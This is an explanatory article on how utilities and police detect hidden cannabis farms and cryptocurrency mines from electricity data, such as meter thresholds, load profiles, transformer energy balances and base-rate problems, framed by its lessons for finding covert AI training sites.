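# Detecting Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining and Cannabis Growing Through Power Anomalies, and What It Shows About Finding Covert AI Training

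## Why do cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines stand out on the power grid?

Indoor cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines use far more electricity than the houses, shops and warehouses that hold them normally would. Both can be legal businesses, but operators have a reason to hide a site if they have no license to grow cannabis, if the government has banned mining, or if they are stealing the power. The site's electricity use is hard to hide. Utilities and police in several countries have searched for such sites by looking for power anomalies, meaning electricity use or gaps in the utility's accounts that differ from what they would expect for that customer or part of the grid.

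People concerned with hidden AI training look at these cases because a training run, the long computation (usually on thousands of linked chips) that produces an AI model, also takes a great deal of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists power grid analysis among the ways to find a covert AI site, meaning a data center whose owners hide its existence or purpose from those entitled to know. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a later survey of such methods, adds that the approach needs utilities' cooperation and that hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw power around the clock. Utilities and police have already faced both problems when searching for cannabis farms and bitcoin mines.

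### Power, energy and the meter

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, usually measured in kilowatts (kW) for a building. Energy is the amount used over time, which utilities bill in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A 1 kW heater that runs for one hour uses 1 kWh. Two customers can use the same amount of energy in a month in very different ways. A 12 kW load that runs for two hours a day and a 1 kW load that never stops both use 720 kWh in 30 days.

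According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, high-voltage transmission lines carry electricity from the power plant to a substation, because less energy is lost in the wires at high voltage. The substation lowers the voltage and feeds the local distribution lines. Near the customers, a distribution transformer, often a drum on a pole or a metal cabinet by the road, lowers the voltage again (to 120 volts for an American household, according to Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity*) and supplies a street or a group of buildings. Each customer's supply then runs through a separate meter. The transformer is the last point where the utility can measure those customers' combined use.

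An analog meter keeps a running total, so each reading shows only how much electricity a customer has used since the last one. A smart meter records use at short intervals and sends the readings to the utility. SMUD's *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025) describes both kinds of meter at the Sacramento Municipal Utility District in California, which wrote it to defend itself in a lawsuit over passing customer data to the police. The utility has about 750,000 smart meters, which record hourly readings and transmit them every four hours. About 700 customers have analog meters, which an employee reads every three months. Over a quarter, the utility gets one number from an analog customer and more than 2,000 from a smart-meter customer. The smart-meter readings form a load profile, which shows when the customer used electricity as well as how much.

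Neither kind of meter shows what the electricity was for. SMUD told the court that its smart meters cannot identify devices, that a spike might be an electric car charging, and that staff who interpret a pattern are guessing until someone sees the equipment. The utility had an interest in playing down how much its data can show, but it is right that the meters cannot identify devices, because an hourly reading gives only the building's total electricity use.

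Some of the electricity that enters the grid never appears in a meter reading. The World Bank divides such losses into technical and non-technical. Technical losses are the energy that wires, transformers and measuring equipment give off, mostly as heat, and every grid has them. Non-technical losses come from outside the physical system, through theft, unpaid bills and errors in the records. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, adds meter tampering and collusion with utility staff. For finding hidden sites, it is more useful to limit non-technical losses to electricity that the utility delivered but did not bill because of theft, tampering or faulty metering. This excludes unpaid bills, since the customers who owe them are already in the utility's records.

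### Cannabis: lamps on a timer

An indoor cannabis farm replaces sunlight with electric lamps. Mills (2025), in *Energy-intensive indoor cultivation drives the cannabis industry's expanding carbon footprint*, describes windowless "plant factories" that maintain clear-sky tropical conditions all year. The lamps heat the room, so the grower has to cool it. The plants give off water vapor, and damp air breeds mold, so the grower also has to dry the air. Fans recirculate the air at 30 to 60 times the rate in a home. Hospitals are heavy energy users, and Mills estimates that a plant factory uses about 40 times as much energy per unit of floor area as a hospital.

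The best close-up measurements come from a licensed grower in Sacramento. In *SevenLeaves 2017 Indoor Horticulture Lighting Study*, Leichliter, Walczyk and colleagues (2018) used sensors to record the equipment's electricity use every minute in two flowering rooms, through two crops in each. One room had 54 high-pressure sodium lamps, the industry standard, rated at 1,000 watts each. The other had 49 LED fixtures that typically draw 595 watts each. Adjusted for weather, the sodium room used 58,438 kWh per crop, over about two months. The lamps used 67 percent of that, cooling and drying 20 percent, and equipment on ordinary sockets the rest. Similarly, *A narrative review on environmental impacts of cannabis cultivation* cites a study from the US Northwest in which lighting, climate control and drying made up 89 percent of an indoor grower's electricity use.

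The LED room used 30 percent less energy in total, because LEDs draw less power and also give off less heat for the air conditioning to remove. But the LED crops yielded 35 to 40 percent less than the grower expected from sodium lamps, although a later crop in the same room did much better. The lower yields may partly explain why growers have been slow to switch. Mills estimates that only 11 percent of plant factories use LEDs. It is unclear how well these findings apply to an illegal farm in a rented house, because Mills found no public measurements of energy use at illicit sites and assumed that it matches use at legal ones.

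High consumption alone would make these places conspicuous, but the timing of that consumption makes them recognizable. Cannabis flowers when the nights are long, so growers control flowering by changing the hours of darkness. The City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), filed in the same lawsuit, describes the usual routine as 18 hours of light and six of darkness for immature plants, then 12 hours of each once they mature. Leichliter and colleagues give a slightly fuller schedule, in which cuttings get light around the clock for a week or two, growing plants get 18 to 24 hours a day for two to five weeks, and flowering plants get 12 hours a day for eight to twelve weeks. The flowering stage uses the most electricity because it lasts longest, needs the brightest light and generally fills at least three times the floor area of the stage before it.

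Lamps on a timer appear as a block on a load profile. The sodium lamps at SevenLeaves drew about 53 kW while on, then nothing for the next twelve hours. They came on at 11 at night, when an ordinary building's demand is falling. The LED fixtures stepped between about 31 kW and a standby draw of 2.4 kW. Cooling blurs the edges of the block somewhat because it varies with the weather, but the lamps follow the timer, and a grower has little freedom to interrupt them. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *Indoor Cannabis Cultivation* (2025) treats these 12-hour cycles as part of an energy "signature" with which the department tried to estimate how much indoor growing goes on.

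### Mining: the same load at noon and at four in the morning

Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies reward people whose computers help maintain the shared record of transactions. To earn the reward, a computer has to find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when put through a fixed formula. Nobody knows a shortcut, so the computers try one number after another, each with a small chance of success. People who do this on more than a small scale use mining machines, which are computers built only for this calculation. A machine's hashrate is the number of these calculations it performs per second.

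The Antminer S21 is a current example. Bitmain's *S21, Specifications*, the manufacturer's data sheet, lists a hashrate of 200 trillion calculations per second and a draw of 3,500 watts at 25 °C, or 17.5 joules per trillion calculations. Unlike a household appliance, the machine has no busy or standby periods, so it draws the same power at any time of day. If its owner switches it off overnight, it has no chance of earning a reward during those hours, while the hardware, already paid for, keeps aging. The owner therefore has reason to run it at full speed without a break as long as the expected reward exceeds the price of the electricity. Hashrate Index (2024), a trade publication, bench-tested an S21 and found that its draw settled after start-up and matched the advertised figures at both 10 and 20 °C.

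Large legal miners do not always draw constant power. *High Resolution Modeling and Analysis of Cryptocurrency Mining's Impact on Power Grids* (2022) compared mining load in Texas with demand on the whole system. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together, and 0 that they have no straight-line relation. The correlation was 0.92 for everything other than mining. For mining it was 0.07 in one comparison and −0.76 in another, so at times miners were cutting their load as other demand rose. They were responding to price. *Expected Revenue, Risk, and Grid Impact of Bitcoin Mining* (2025) explains that miners can cut their load quickly and tend to do so when demand peaks and power becomes expensive. A miner in a house on a flat tariff has no such incentive, nor does one who steals the power, so hidden mines can reasonably be expected to draw constant power.

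### How large is the excess?

Suppose a grower hangs sixteen lamps. At the spacing that Leichliter and colleagues report for commercial growers, one sodium lamp for every 16 to 25 square feet of plants, they would cover between 256 and 400 square feet, about the floor of a garage. The number of lamps is an assumption. The 1 kW rating is that of the sodium lamps at SevenLeaves, and 0.6 kW rounds the typical draw of the LEDs there; SMUD's *Amplified Farms success story*, about another Sacramento grower, has 660 watts for LEDs against 1,000 for sodium. With the lamps lit for 12 hours a day over a 30-day month, the sums are:

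16 × 1 kW × 12 hours × 30 days = 5,760 kWh

16 × 0.6 kW × 12 hours × 30 days = 3,456 kWh

One mining machine with the S21's rated draw, running without a break, gives:

3.5 kW × 24 hours × 30 days = 2,520 kWh

For comparison, the average American residential customer used 865 kWh a month in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Residential electric bills in Hawaii and Connecticut* (2025).

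| Load | kWh in 30 days | Multiple of the average US home |
|---|---|---|
| Average US residential customer | 865 | 1 |
| One 3.5 kW mining machine, all day | 2,520 | 2.9 |
| Sixteen 0.6 kW lamps, 12 hours a day | 3,456 | 4.0 |
| Sixteen 1 kW lamps, 12 hours a day | 5,760 | 6.7 |

The lamp figures understate a working farm's electricity use because they leave out cooling, drying and fans. If a garage full of plants used the same share of its electricity for these as the rooms at SevenLeaves, the totals would rise to roughly 8,600 kWh with sodium lamps and 5,600 kWh with LEDs. Anyone living in the house would add their own use.

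Even so, the monthly total is a weaker clue than the table suggests. The 865 kWh is an average, and households vary widely. EIA reports that customers in Louisiana draw more than twice as much from the grid as those in California, largely because of summer air conditioning and electric heating. A big house in a hot state with an electric car may well use as much as a small house with a mining machine. A single S21 would also use less than 2,800 kWh a month, the latest of several thresholds Sacramento police have used to pick out homes. More efficient lamps also bring a cannabis farm's use closer to that of ordinary heavy users.

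Hourly electricity use distinguishes these customers better than monthly totals do. The average home uses 865 kWh a month, or about 1.2 kW on average, but its use rises in the morning and evening and falls while people sleep. A mining machine adds a constant 3.5 kW day and night. Sixteen sodium lamps add 16 kW when they are on, and they switch on and off on a schedule.

### Heavy use and missing power

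All of this assumes that the electricity passes through the meter. When it does, the utility's billing records contain the anomaly, and the customer has usually paid for the power. These records are hard to interpret because bakeries, heated pools and families with two electric cars also use a lot of electricity.

Many operators would rather not leave that record or pay for the power. At the average US residential price for 2024, 16.5 cents per kWh, the sixteen sodium lamps cost about $950 a month to run and the mining machine about $416. Energy often makes up around 40 percent of legal indoor growers' operating costs, according to Mills. A meter bypass, an illegal connection that takes power from the supply without passing it through the meter, removes both the expense and the suspicious reading, so the building's bill can look normal.

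UK Power Networks' *Non-technical losses*, a page by a British grid operator, defines losses as the difference between the energy that enters the distribution network and the energy recorded as leaving it, so stolen power adds to losses. The 5,760 kWh missing from the grower's meter still flows through the distribution transformer, where a utility that measures the combined supply can compare it with the sum of its customers' readings. The utility can then detect that power is missing from the street, but not which building took it. Only a site with its own generator keeps its consumption out of both the meter readings and the transformer measurements, and Mills attributes about 5 percent of the electricity in illicit growing to off-grid diesel.

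## How can a utility pick out a suspicious customer from meter readings?

A utility cannot send someone to every address, so it uses meter readings to draw up a shortlist. It can list everyone whose monthly total exceeds a set number, or compare each customer with similar buildings or with the same customer's use a year earlier. If it has hourly readings, it can also check whether the load profile looks like that of a mining machine or a room full of grow lamps. Because hidden farms and mines are rare, innocent customers usually outnumber guilty ones on the list, even when the method is good.

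### A fixed threshold on monthly use

A threshold needs only billing data, so it works with analog meters as well as smart ones. Dividing a monthly threshold by the roughly 730 hours in a month gives the constant load that would reach it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a study of whether grid data could reveal hidden AI chips, Parshall (2026) does this calculation for Sacramento. The threshold for putting a home on the list there was once 7,000 kWh a month, or 9.6 kW, and later 2,800 kWh, or 3.8 kW. British Columbia's legal threshold of 93 kWh a day is close to the later Sacramento figure, at 3.9 kW.

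The threshold a utility chooses determines which farms it can find. A garage with sixteen LED lamps uses about 5,600 kWh a month, including cooling and fans, which is below the higher Sacramento threshold but twice the lower one. A lower threshold also flags many more ordinary homes, especially those with electric heating. Suppose a house needs an average of 5 kW of heat through a cold January. Plain electric heaters would use about 3,600 kWh, enough to cross the lower threshold on heating alone. A heat pump that delivers three units of heat for each unit of electricity would use about 1,200 kWh.

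Other innocent uses matter mostly in combination. An electric car driven 1,000 miles a month adds roughly 300 kWh, which would not push an average American home over 2,800 kWh but might push a large house with a heated pool past that level. A home oxygen concentrator runs day and night but draws only a few hundred watts. The utility can rule out many electrically heated homes by checking whether the excess lasts into spring, but this takes several months, and pool heaters may start up just as house heating stops.

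### Comparison with the customer's past and with similar buildings

Comparing customers' readings with their own past use avoids some of these mistakes, because a house that has always had electric heating will have used a lot last January too. The utility needs at least a year of readings to do this. Writing about Iran in *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection*, Shakoor (2024) calls this the conventional method and considers it effective against beginners who plug a single machine into their home supply. One machine would nearly quadruple the average American home's monthly use, which supports this view.

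Some utilities use this comparison as a rule. According to Parshall, a Kentucky electricity cooperative examines accounts that use less than 50 percent or more than 150 percent of their use in the same period a year earlier. Parshall acknowledges that AI wrote the appendices describing this and many other real cases, so the details call for some caution. The lower limit would catch customers whose meters no longer record all their use. If a new electric car adds 300 kWh a month, a household that previously used 500 kWh a month would exceed the upper limit, but one that used 865 kWh would not. A family that replaced a gas boiler with a heat pump would very likely exceed it in the first winter.

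The method fails when a customer has no earlier record of normal use to compare with. Someone who rents a house and installs grow lamps in the first week has high but steady readings from the start. Shakoor describes a related problem at factories and farms with large electricity supplies, where some owners shut down their less profitable production lines and run mining machines instead, so their total consumption hardly changes.

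A utility can instead estimate how much power a building of that kind ought to use. For this it needs to know the floor area, the type of business or household and, especially, the heating, but it often lacks this information. Energiforsk's *Electricity consumer classification using supervised machine learning* (2021), a Swedish report, found that grid operators lack good information on their customers partly because nobody has to tell them which heating system a house uses. An electrically heated house compared with gas-heated neighbors will look suspicious all winter. The report tries to infer the heating type from smart-meter readings, weather and building data. If the inference is wrong, the utility will compare the house with houses that are heated differently.

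Officials in Russia have used a simpler comparison that needs no building data. According to Parshall, inspectors are likely to visit a flat that uses more than 30 to 40 percent of its apartment building's electricity. This catches fewer miners in larger buildings, where a flat must draw more power to reach that share. If the other flats average 0.5 kW each, a flat in a building of 20 reaches 30 percent at about 4 kW, which is one mining machine plus ordinary household use. In a building of 100 flats, it would have to draw about 21 kW, roughly the draw of six machines.

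Researchers at South Ural State University have worked on a more elaborate version, in which a smart meter compares a customer's use with a forecast. www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, reported that the method is aimed at miners who sign household contracts and then connect loads of up to 200 kW. That is about 170 times the average American home's load, so even a crude threshold would be enough to detect it. A single machine in a house with electric heating would be harder to detect with a forecast.

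### Matching the load profile

The simplest measure for detecting mining from hourly readings is the load factor, which is a customer's average load divided by their peak load. A building that contains only mining machines has a load factor close to 1. Parshall puts a typical business at about 0.5, because it is open by day and closed at night.

Few ordinary buildings draw power as steadily as a mine, but it is unclear how few. Parshall looked for buildings that average at least 50 kW and have a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. These made up 6 of 796 buildings (0.8 percent) in a collection of real meter readings, but only about 7.5 of 492,000 (0.002 percent) in a computer model of the US building stock. The real readings are a convenience sample, and the model may leave out odd but legitimate customers, so the true share could lie anywhere between. Parshall estimates that 943,000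 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. If the same shares held for all of them, a search for steady loads would flag about 14 innocent buildings based on the model, or about 7,100 based on the real readings.

Load factor works less well for detecting a mine in a house, because the other appliances still cause peaks. A home that averages 1.2 kW and peaks at 5 kW has a load factor of 0.24. Adding a 3.5 kW mining machine raises the average to 4.7 kW and the peak to 8.5 kW. The load factor is then 0.55, which is unremarkable for a business. The lowest reading of the day is a better clue, because in this home it would never fall below 3.5 kW.

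Load factor does not help identify cannabis growing. Lamps on a 12-hour cycle have a load factor of about 0.5, the same as the typical business, so the utility has to look for the block they make on the load profile. Several innocent loads make a similar block. Parking lot floodlights also stay on for about half the day, but they follow dusk and dawn, so their block grows in winter and shrinks in summer. A car charger on a timer starts at the same minute each night but stops whenever the battery is full. A shop may keep regular hours but often closes on Sundays or holidays. Telling these loads apart from a cannabis farm takes weeks of readings, or months for the floodlights.

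The methods work well together because the simpler ones can reduce the number of customers that the more demanding ones have to check. *Mining behavior detection method based on electric power data and storage medium*, a Chinese patent (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), describes a method that first selects customers whose average daily use exceeds a threshold for mining and only then analyzes the sequence of their readings. In *Research on monitoring technology of power stealing behavior in bitcoin mining*, Kang, Shang and colleagues (2022) also used electricity data to look for miners and found that their use was high and steady.

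Some smart meters measure more than energy, and the extra readings might help distinguish two steady loads of the same size. Amiri and Askari (2022) tried this for Iran in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*. As Shakoor describes the method, it first picks out customers whose use has changed noticeably, then applies a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a computer learns from examples. The questions use the time, the power, the voltage and the power factor, which shows how efficiently a device uses the current it draws. Shakoor reports that the main weakness is a high rate of false positives, because water pumps and electric heaters produce similar readings. This is a serious problem because pumps and heaters are far more common than mining machines.

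### The Berkeley model of cannabis growing

The largest known attempt to recognize cannabis farms from their load profiles is a University of California, Berkeley project on how unlicensed indoor growing had changed since legalization. The California Department of Cannabis Control published a short summary of it in December 2025. The researchers built a reference pattern from data on licensed indoor growers and on unlicensed sites that the authorities already knew about. They then used utility data to test the pattern on customers who were not growing cannabis, including other heavy users. Finally, they applied a machine-learning model to 250,000 homes and businesses for the years 2020 to 2023, and adjusted it to make it more reliable.

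According to the summary, indoor growing in Pacific Gas and Electric's service area, which covers much of northern and central California, rose most sharply from 2020 to 2021. Its incidence was high and kept rising in the South Central Valley, and it also rose steadily in the Sierra. The North Coast had the lowest incidence, and growth leveled off after 2021 there, on the Central Coast, and in the North Central Valley.

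One strength of the design is that the researchers tested the pattern against other heavy users, whom a careless method would flag. But the summary gives neither error rates nor an estimate of how many farms there are, and no full report with those figures appears to be public. The omission matters even for regional trends. Suppose one customer in 1,000 runs a farm, and the model catches 90 percent of farms and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 250,000 users, it would flag about 225 farms and 2,500 innocent customers. More people staying at home in 2020 or buying electric cars could then change the number of flagged customers more than a change in cannabis growing would.

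Researchers can correct for false positives if they know the error rates. They subtract the false-positive rate from the share of customers flagged, then divide by the difference between the catch rate and the false-positive rate:

(1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

This gives the right answer, one farm per 1,000 customers. But if the researchers believed the false-positive rate was 0.9 percent when it was really 1 percent, the same calculation would give 2.1 farms per 1,000, more than twice the true number. Also, the unlicensed sites in the model's training examples had all been found already, and farms that nobody has found may look different.

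### Why laboratory scores are too high

Shakoor found only a small number of studies on detecting miners. There is much more research on electricity theft, and it shows that a method's published score can be far from its performance in the field. Alfaverh, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Electricity Theft Detection from Electricity and Gas Measurements Using Machine Learning*, tested several algorithms on about 560,000 hourly records from 16 kinds of American building. The best combination was more than 95 percent accurate, doing almost perfectly on restaurants and shops but worse on residential customers, whose habits vary more.

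The creators of this dataset made artificial thefts by altering ordinary readings, for example by scaling them down or setting them to zero, so the data contain no real thief, cannabis farm or mine. Only one of the 16 building types, the mid-rise apartment block, is a home. Alfaverh and colleagues warn that their scores do not estimate how the method would perform in real use. They say it would be more realistic to train on earlier months and test on later ones, or to keep all of a customer's records in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise an algorithm may do well partly because it was trained on other hours from the same customer. The researchers' survey of earlier work found accuracies of up to 97.7 percent on artificial thefts and generally lower scores on real ones.

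They also balanced the data by generating extra, artificial examples of theft, because theft is the less common class and an algorithm trained on few examples of it tends to miss it. This is a sensible way to train, but a score from balanced test data doesn't predict how well the algorithm will work in a real town. For example, a test might catch 90 percent of cannabis farms and wrongly flag 1 percent of other homes. Among 100 farms and 100 ordinary homes, it would flag 90 farms and one ordinary home, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. In a real town, far fewer than half of homes are cannabis farms, so a much smaller share of its flags would be right.

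### How rare farms turn good tests into bad lists

Suppose that 100 of a city's 100,000 homes hide a farm, so the base rate, the share of customers who are in fact running a hidden operation, is 0.1 percent. The same test now flags 90 of the 100 farms. It also flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 homes, which is 999. The list has 1,089 addresses, and the share that are right is:

90 ÷ (90 + 999) = 8.3%

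About eleven of every twelve homes on the list are innocent, although the test itself is no worse than before. Its accuracy, the share of all homes it classifies correctly, is 99 percent, but a test that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 percent accurate. For half the flags to be right, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than 90 of the 99,900 ordinary homes, or fewer than one in a thousand.

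A second check can greatly improve the list. Suppose it confirms 80 percent of the farms on the list and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the innocent homes. Although this test is weaker than the first, it leaves 72 farms and about 50 innocent homes, so 59 percent of the remaining flags are correct. However, the utility now misses 28 of the 100 farms instead of 10.

That calculation assumes the two checks are independent, meaning that the second is no more likely to flag an innocent home the first one flagged than any other innocent home. Two tests of the same meter readings are rarely independent. A water pump that runs all day exceeds the threshold for monthly use and also has the flat profile of a mining machine. If the second check also flags half of the 999 innocent homes the first one flagged, only 13 percent of the final flags are correct.

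| Farms among 100,000 homes | Checks | Farms flagged | Innocent homes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First test only | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | First test only | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1,000 | First test only | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | Independent second check | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| 100 | Second check with half the same false positives | 72 | 500 | 13% |

The best second check therefore uses a different kind of evidence. Mining machines need the internet, while heaters and pumps generally do not. Parshall cites a Russian report of an experiment in Dagestan, in the North Caucasus, where engineers cut the internet in two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW (3,200 kW), equivalent to about 900 mining machines. The experiment gave a total for the villages, but meter readings taken at least hourly could in principle show which houses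 the drop came from. Cutting the internet would not expose cannabis growers, since their lamps would stay on. To find miners with less disruption, Shakoor suggests that the electricity and telephone companies compare their records, although miners can disguise their internet traffic.

Utilities that look for stolen power do better than 8 percent. According to Parshall, the Spanish utility Endesa said in 2021 that inspections chosen with the help of AI found theft half the time, and its 428,000 inspections in 2024 found about 71,000 cases, or 17 percent. These figures cover every kind of theft, which is more common than hidden farms, and a utility can choose to inspect only its strongest leads. They also don't measure how many thieves the inspectors never visited.

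How much a poor hit rate matters depends on what the utility does with the list. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each customer's heating and past bills would need about four weeks to check 999 false positives. If the utility instead sends the list straight to the police, 999 households come under suspicion for using a lot of electricity.

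## How can a utility find power that never passes through a meter?

A meter bypass defeats every check on customers' readings, but the stolen power still flows through the distribution transformer. A utility can find it with an energy balance, which compares the energy it supplies to a street with the total recorded by the customers' meters there.

### The energy balance

Some energy always turns to heat in the wires, so the utility also subtracts an estimate of the technical loss:

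unexplained energy = energy measured at the transformer − sum of customers' meters − estimated technical loss

*Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) turns this into a test by adding an allowance for error in the loss estimate. The utility suspects theft only if the unexplained energy exceeds the allowance.

Suppose one transformer supplies 50 homes, whose meters each record the American average of 865 kWh a month. One home also runs four mining machines on a bypass. At 3.5 kW each, they use 10,080 kWh in 30 days. Assume 4 percent of the energy leaving the transformer is lost on the way, about what a British study cited by Parshall calculated for low-voltage networks.

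| | kWh in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Energy measured at the transformer | 55,550 |
| Sum of 50 customers' meters | −43,250 |
| Estimated technical loss (4%) | −2,220 |
| Unexplained energy | 10,080 |

All three figures contain errors. A transformer meter that is accurate to 0.5 percent could be wrong by about 280 kWh. If the customers' meters all read 1 percent low, their total would be about 430 kWh short. The loss estimate is the least certain. In the British study, losses calculated from half-hourly readings came out 9 to 24 percent too low, because losses rise with the square of the current and half-hourly averages smooth out the peaks. A 24 percent error in the loss estimate would be about 530 kWh.

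If all three errors pointed the same way, they would produce a false gap of about 1,240 kWh, equivalent to a constant load of 1.7 kW. A smaller gap could therefore be measurement error, but a single 3.5 kW mining machine would stand out. In practice some meters read high and others low, so the combined error is usually smaller.

The margin grows with the number of customers. The patent application *System for Accurately Detecting Electricity Theft* (2010) explains that the balance works well at a transformer with ten or fewer customers, because the total line loss there is only a fraction of what one customer uses. Higher up the grid, the loss is many times one customer's use. In British Columbia, a feeder (a medium-voltage line that supplies many transformers) serves about 1,300 customers on average. With the same percentage errors as in the example, the margin on such a feeder would be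 about 45 kW, enough to hide a dozen mining machines. Parshall found no published measurement of the smallest theft a utility can detect on a real feeder.

Few utilities say how large a gap has to be before they investigate. Parshall found one exception, the State Grid Corporation of China, which runs most of the country's grid and treats a monthly loss of up to 7 percent of a transformer's supply as normal. In the example above, the total loss is 22 percent, and it would be about 9 percent with one mining machine instead of four, both above this limit. A fixed limit is unfair to villages with long wires, which lose more power even without theft. State Grid's branch in Jiangsu province lowered its limit from 10 percent in 2013 to 5 percent in 2015, then began setting a separate limit for each transformer based on its expected loss.

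If the transformer and the customers' meters all record hourly, the utility can track how the gap between the transformer's reading and the meters' total changes over the day. Mining machines leave a constant gap, and grow lamps leave one that starts and stops at the same times each day. The utility can also look for a sudden widening of the gap. This avoids some of the errors above, because a meter that always reads 1 percent low does so before and after a thief connects.

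Parshall tried this with measurements from the California Institute of Technology's campus, subtracting the building meters' readings from the total supply. The remainder typically fluctuated by about 4 to 5 kW, so a new 26 kW load would stand out clearly. But ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day, and a load that was already running when monitoring began would have been counted as normal loss. The campus meters also take a reading every second, while utilities usually collect one every 15 minutes or every hour.

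The balance reveals only energy that no meter records. A grower who pays for all the power adds the same amount to the transformer's reading and to the customers' total, so the difference between them doesn't change. To find such growers, utilities also need to check individual customers' readings.

### From a street to a house

The gap in the example is a total for all 50 homes, so it doesn't show which one is stealing power, and the thief's own meter readings may not either. The utility can narrow the search by measuring smaller parts of the street. *Efficient Power Theft Detection for Residential Consumers Using Mean Shift Data Mining* (2019) calculates the balance separately for each line leaving the transformer. In the paper's example, one of two lines had far larger unexplained losses than the other. If each line served half of the 50 homes, the utility would have 25 left to check.

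Voltage readings can narrow the search further. Voltage drops along a wire that carries current, and the drop increases with the current. Four mining machines on a 240-volt supply draw about 58 amps. Through wiring with a resistance of 0.05 ohms, they would lower the voltage by about 2.9 volts. If the voltage at a house is lower than the metered use on the street can explain, someone nearby is probably drawing unmetered current. Houses that share the same stretch of cable also have some of the drop, so the readings may leave several houses as suspects.

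Many smart meters already measure voltage. According to Netbeheer Nederland (2026), the Dutch grid operators' association, its members can read ten-minute averages remotely and use them to investigate problems with solar panels. But detecting small voltage differences requires precise meters. Parshall cites a simulation of a line with 55 customers in which a voltage-based method was more than 90 percent accurate with 0.1 percent class meters, but only about 60 percent accurate with 2 percent class meters.

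A crew can also measure the current directly. A clamp meter closes around a wire and senses its magnetic field, so the crew doesn't have to cut the cable. If the wire into a house carries 65 amps while the utility's meter records 7, the other 58 are leaving somewhere between the clamp and the meter. The crew will miss the theft if the illegal connection joins the cable before the clamp, or if the house has a second cable they don't know about. SmartGridsInfo (2019), a Spanish trade publication, reported that inspectors at the utility Endesa use cable tracers and small cameras to find such second connections underground or inside walls.

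Thermal cameras can show where a building gives off heat from lamps or machines. *ECLI:NL:GHSHE:2018:5053* (2018), a judgment by the Dutch appeal court Gerechtshof 's-Hertogenbosch, describes a search that combined several of these methods. In March 2016, an anonymous caller reported a smell of cannabis at two neighboring addresses. Investigators measured the load on the main cable, which supplied nine premises, for about a week in May and about a week in September. Both measurements suggested that two farms were running. In October, an infrared check showed an unusual difference in heat between two pipes on the roof of the first house, but nothing remarkable at the second. Another measurement of the cable showed a load that came on at about six in the evening and went off at about six in the morning, which a fraud inspector from the grid operator Enexis recognized as the pattern of grow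 lamps on timers.

Police entered the first house and found a working farm. The cable had been carrying much more power than that farm used, so they also entered the second house, where they found lamps, transformers, fans and pots. The court ruled that the tip, the measurements and the unexplained load together justified the entry, and fined the occupant €500 for possessing the equipment. Police would have ruled out this house if they had relied on the thermal camera alone. The judgment describes growing equipment there but no crop, so the second house may not have been using the missing power. The search took more than six months, even though the cable served only nine premises and two addresses had been named in advance.

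Someone still has to see the unmetered connection. BC Hydro, British Columbia's main utility, explains on its page *Electricity theft* that its investigators, who are former law enforcement officers, confirm a theft before the utility complains to the police, who can then obtain a search warrant. The page also lists signs that neighbors might notice, such as a broken tag on a meter or cut wires sticking out of the meter.

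### Machine learning on customers' readings

Most research on electricity theft tries to identify thieves directly from customers' meter readings. Much of it uses a dataset released by State Grid, which contains the daily consumption of about 42,000 Chinese customers from 2014 to 2016. Each customer has one label, thief or honest, and about 3,600 (9 percent) are labeled thieves. The labels do not show when a theft began or how the customer did it.

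A neural network by Zheng and colleagues is one of the best-known methods tested on this dataset. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) says that one part of the network looks for breaks in the regular rhythm of honest customers' use, while the other looks at broader features of the data. Given a random thief and a random honest customer, the network ranks the thief as more suspicious a little under 80 percent of the time. Later studies often report accuracies above 90 percent, but a program that called every customer in this dataset honest would be 91 percent accurate.

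The training labels are one reason to expect worse results in the field. *Large-Scale Detection of Non-Technical Losses in Imbalanced Data Sets* (2016) describes how utilities train their algorithms on inspection results. These algorithms, like the Berkeley model of cannabis growing, therefore learn mainly from cases someone has already found. Uncaught thieves may enter the training data as honest customers, which trains the algorithms to miss others like them.

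When a customer moves half the household's load onto an illegal connection that bypasses the meter, the readings drop suddenly, and an algorithm can learn to recognize that drop. But if a new tenant runs mining machines on a bypass from the start, the meter accurately records the rest of the home's use, which looks like that of an ordinary household. More training data won't help the algorithm detect the machines, because the meter never measured their power.

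Recent work tries to use more information about the grid's structure. *Spatio-Temporal Grid Intelligence* (2026) criticizes several earlier methods for ignoring how the grid connects customers, and proposes combining a model of those connections with customers' consumption over time. Banerjee and colleagues compare consumption at each level of the grid, from homes to buildings to neighborhoods, with recent use and use a year earlier, and report high accuracy on benchmark data. Checking several levels could help detect bypasses if the building or neighborhood has its own meter. But if its total is only the sum of the customers' readings, the stolen power will be missing at every level.

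### How often inspectors find theft

The hit rate, the share of visits that find theft, is a better test of a utility's methods than accuracy on a dataset. Few utilities publish it, and they calculate it in different ways.

| Utility and period | Which visits | Share that found theft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endesa, Spain, 2018 | The company's inspections | 40% | SmartGridsInfo |
| Endesa, about 2020 | Inspections, with AI in use | 50% | Endesa |
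| Endesa, 2024 | About 428,000 inspections | 17% | Endesa (2025) |
| Endesa, 2024 | About 17,500 following tips from the public | 20% | Endesa |
| Endesa, 2025 | 22,000 following tips from the public | About 27% | Endesa (2026) |
| CenterPoint, Texas, about 2015 | Field visits to suspected thefts | 50–60% | Parshall |
| HEDNO, Greece, 2025 | 1,155 checks of large customers in tourist areas | At least 17% | Parshall |

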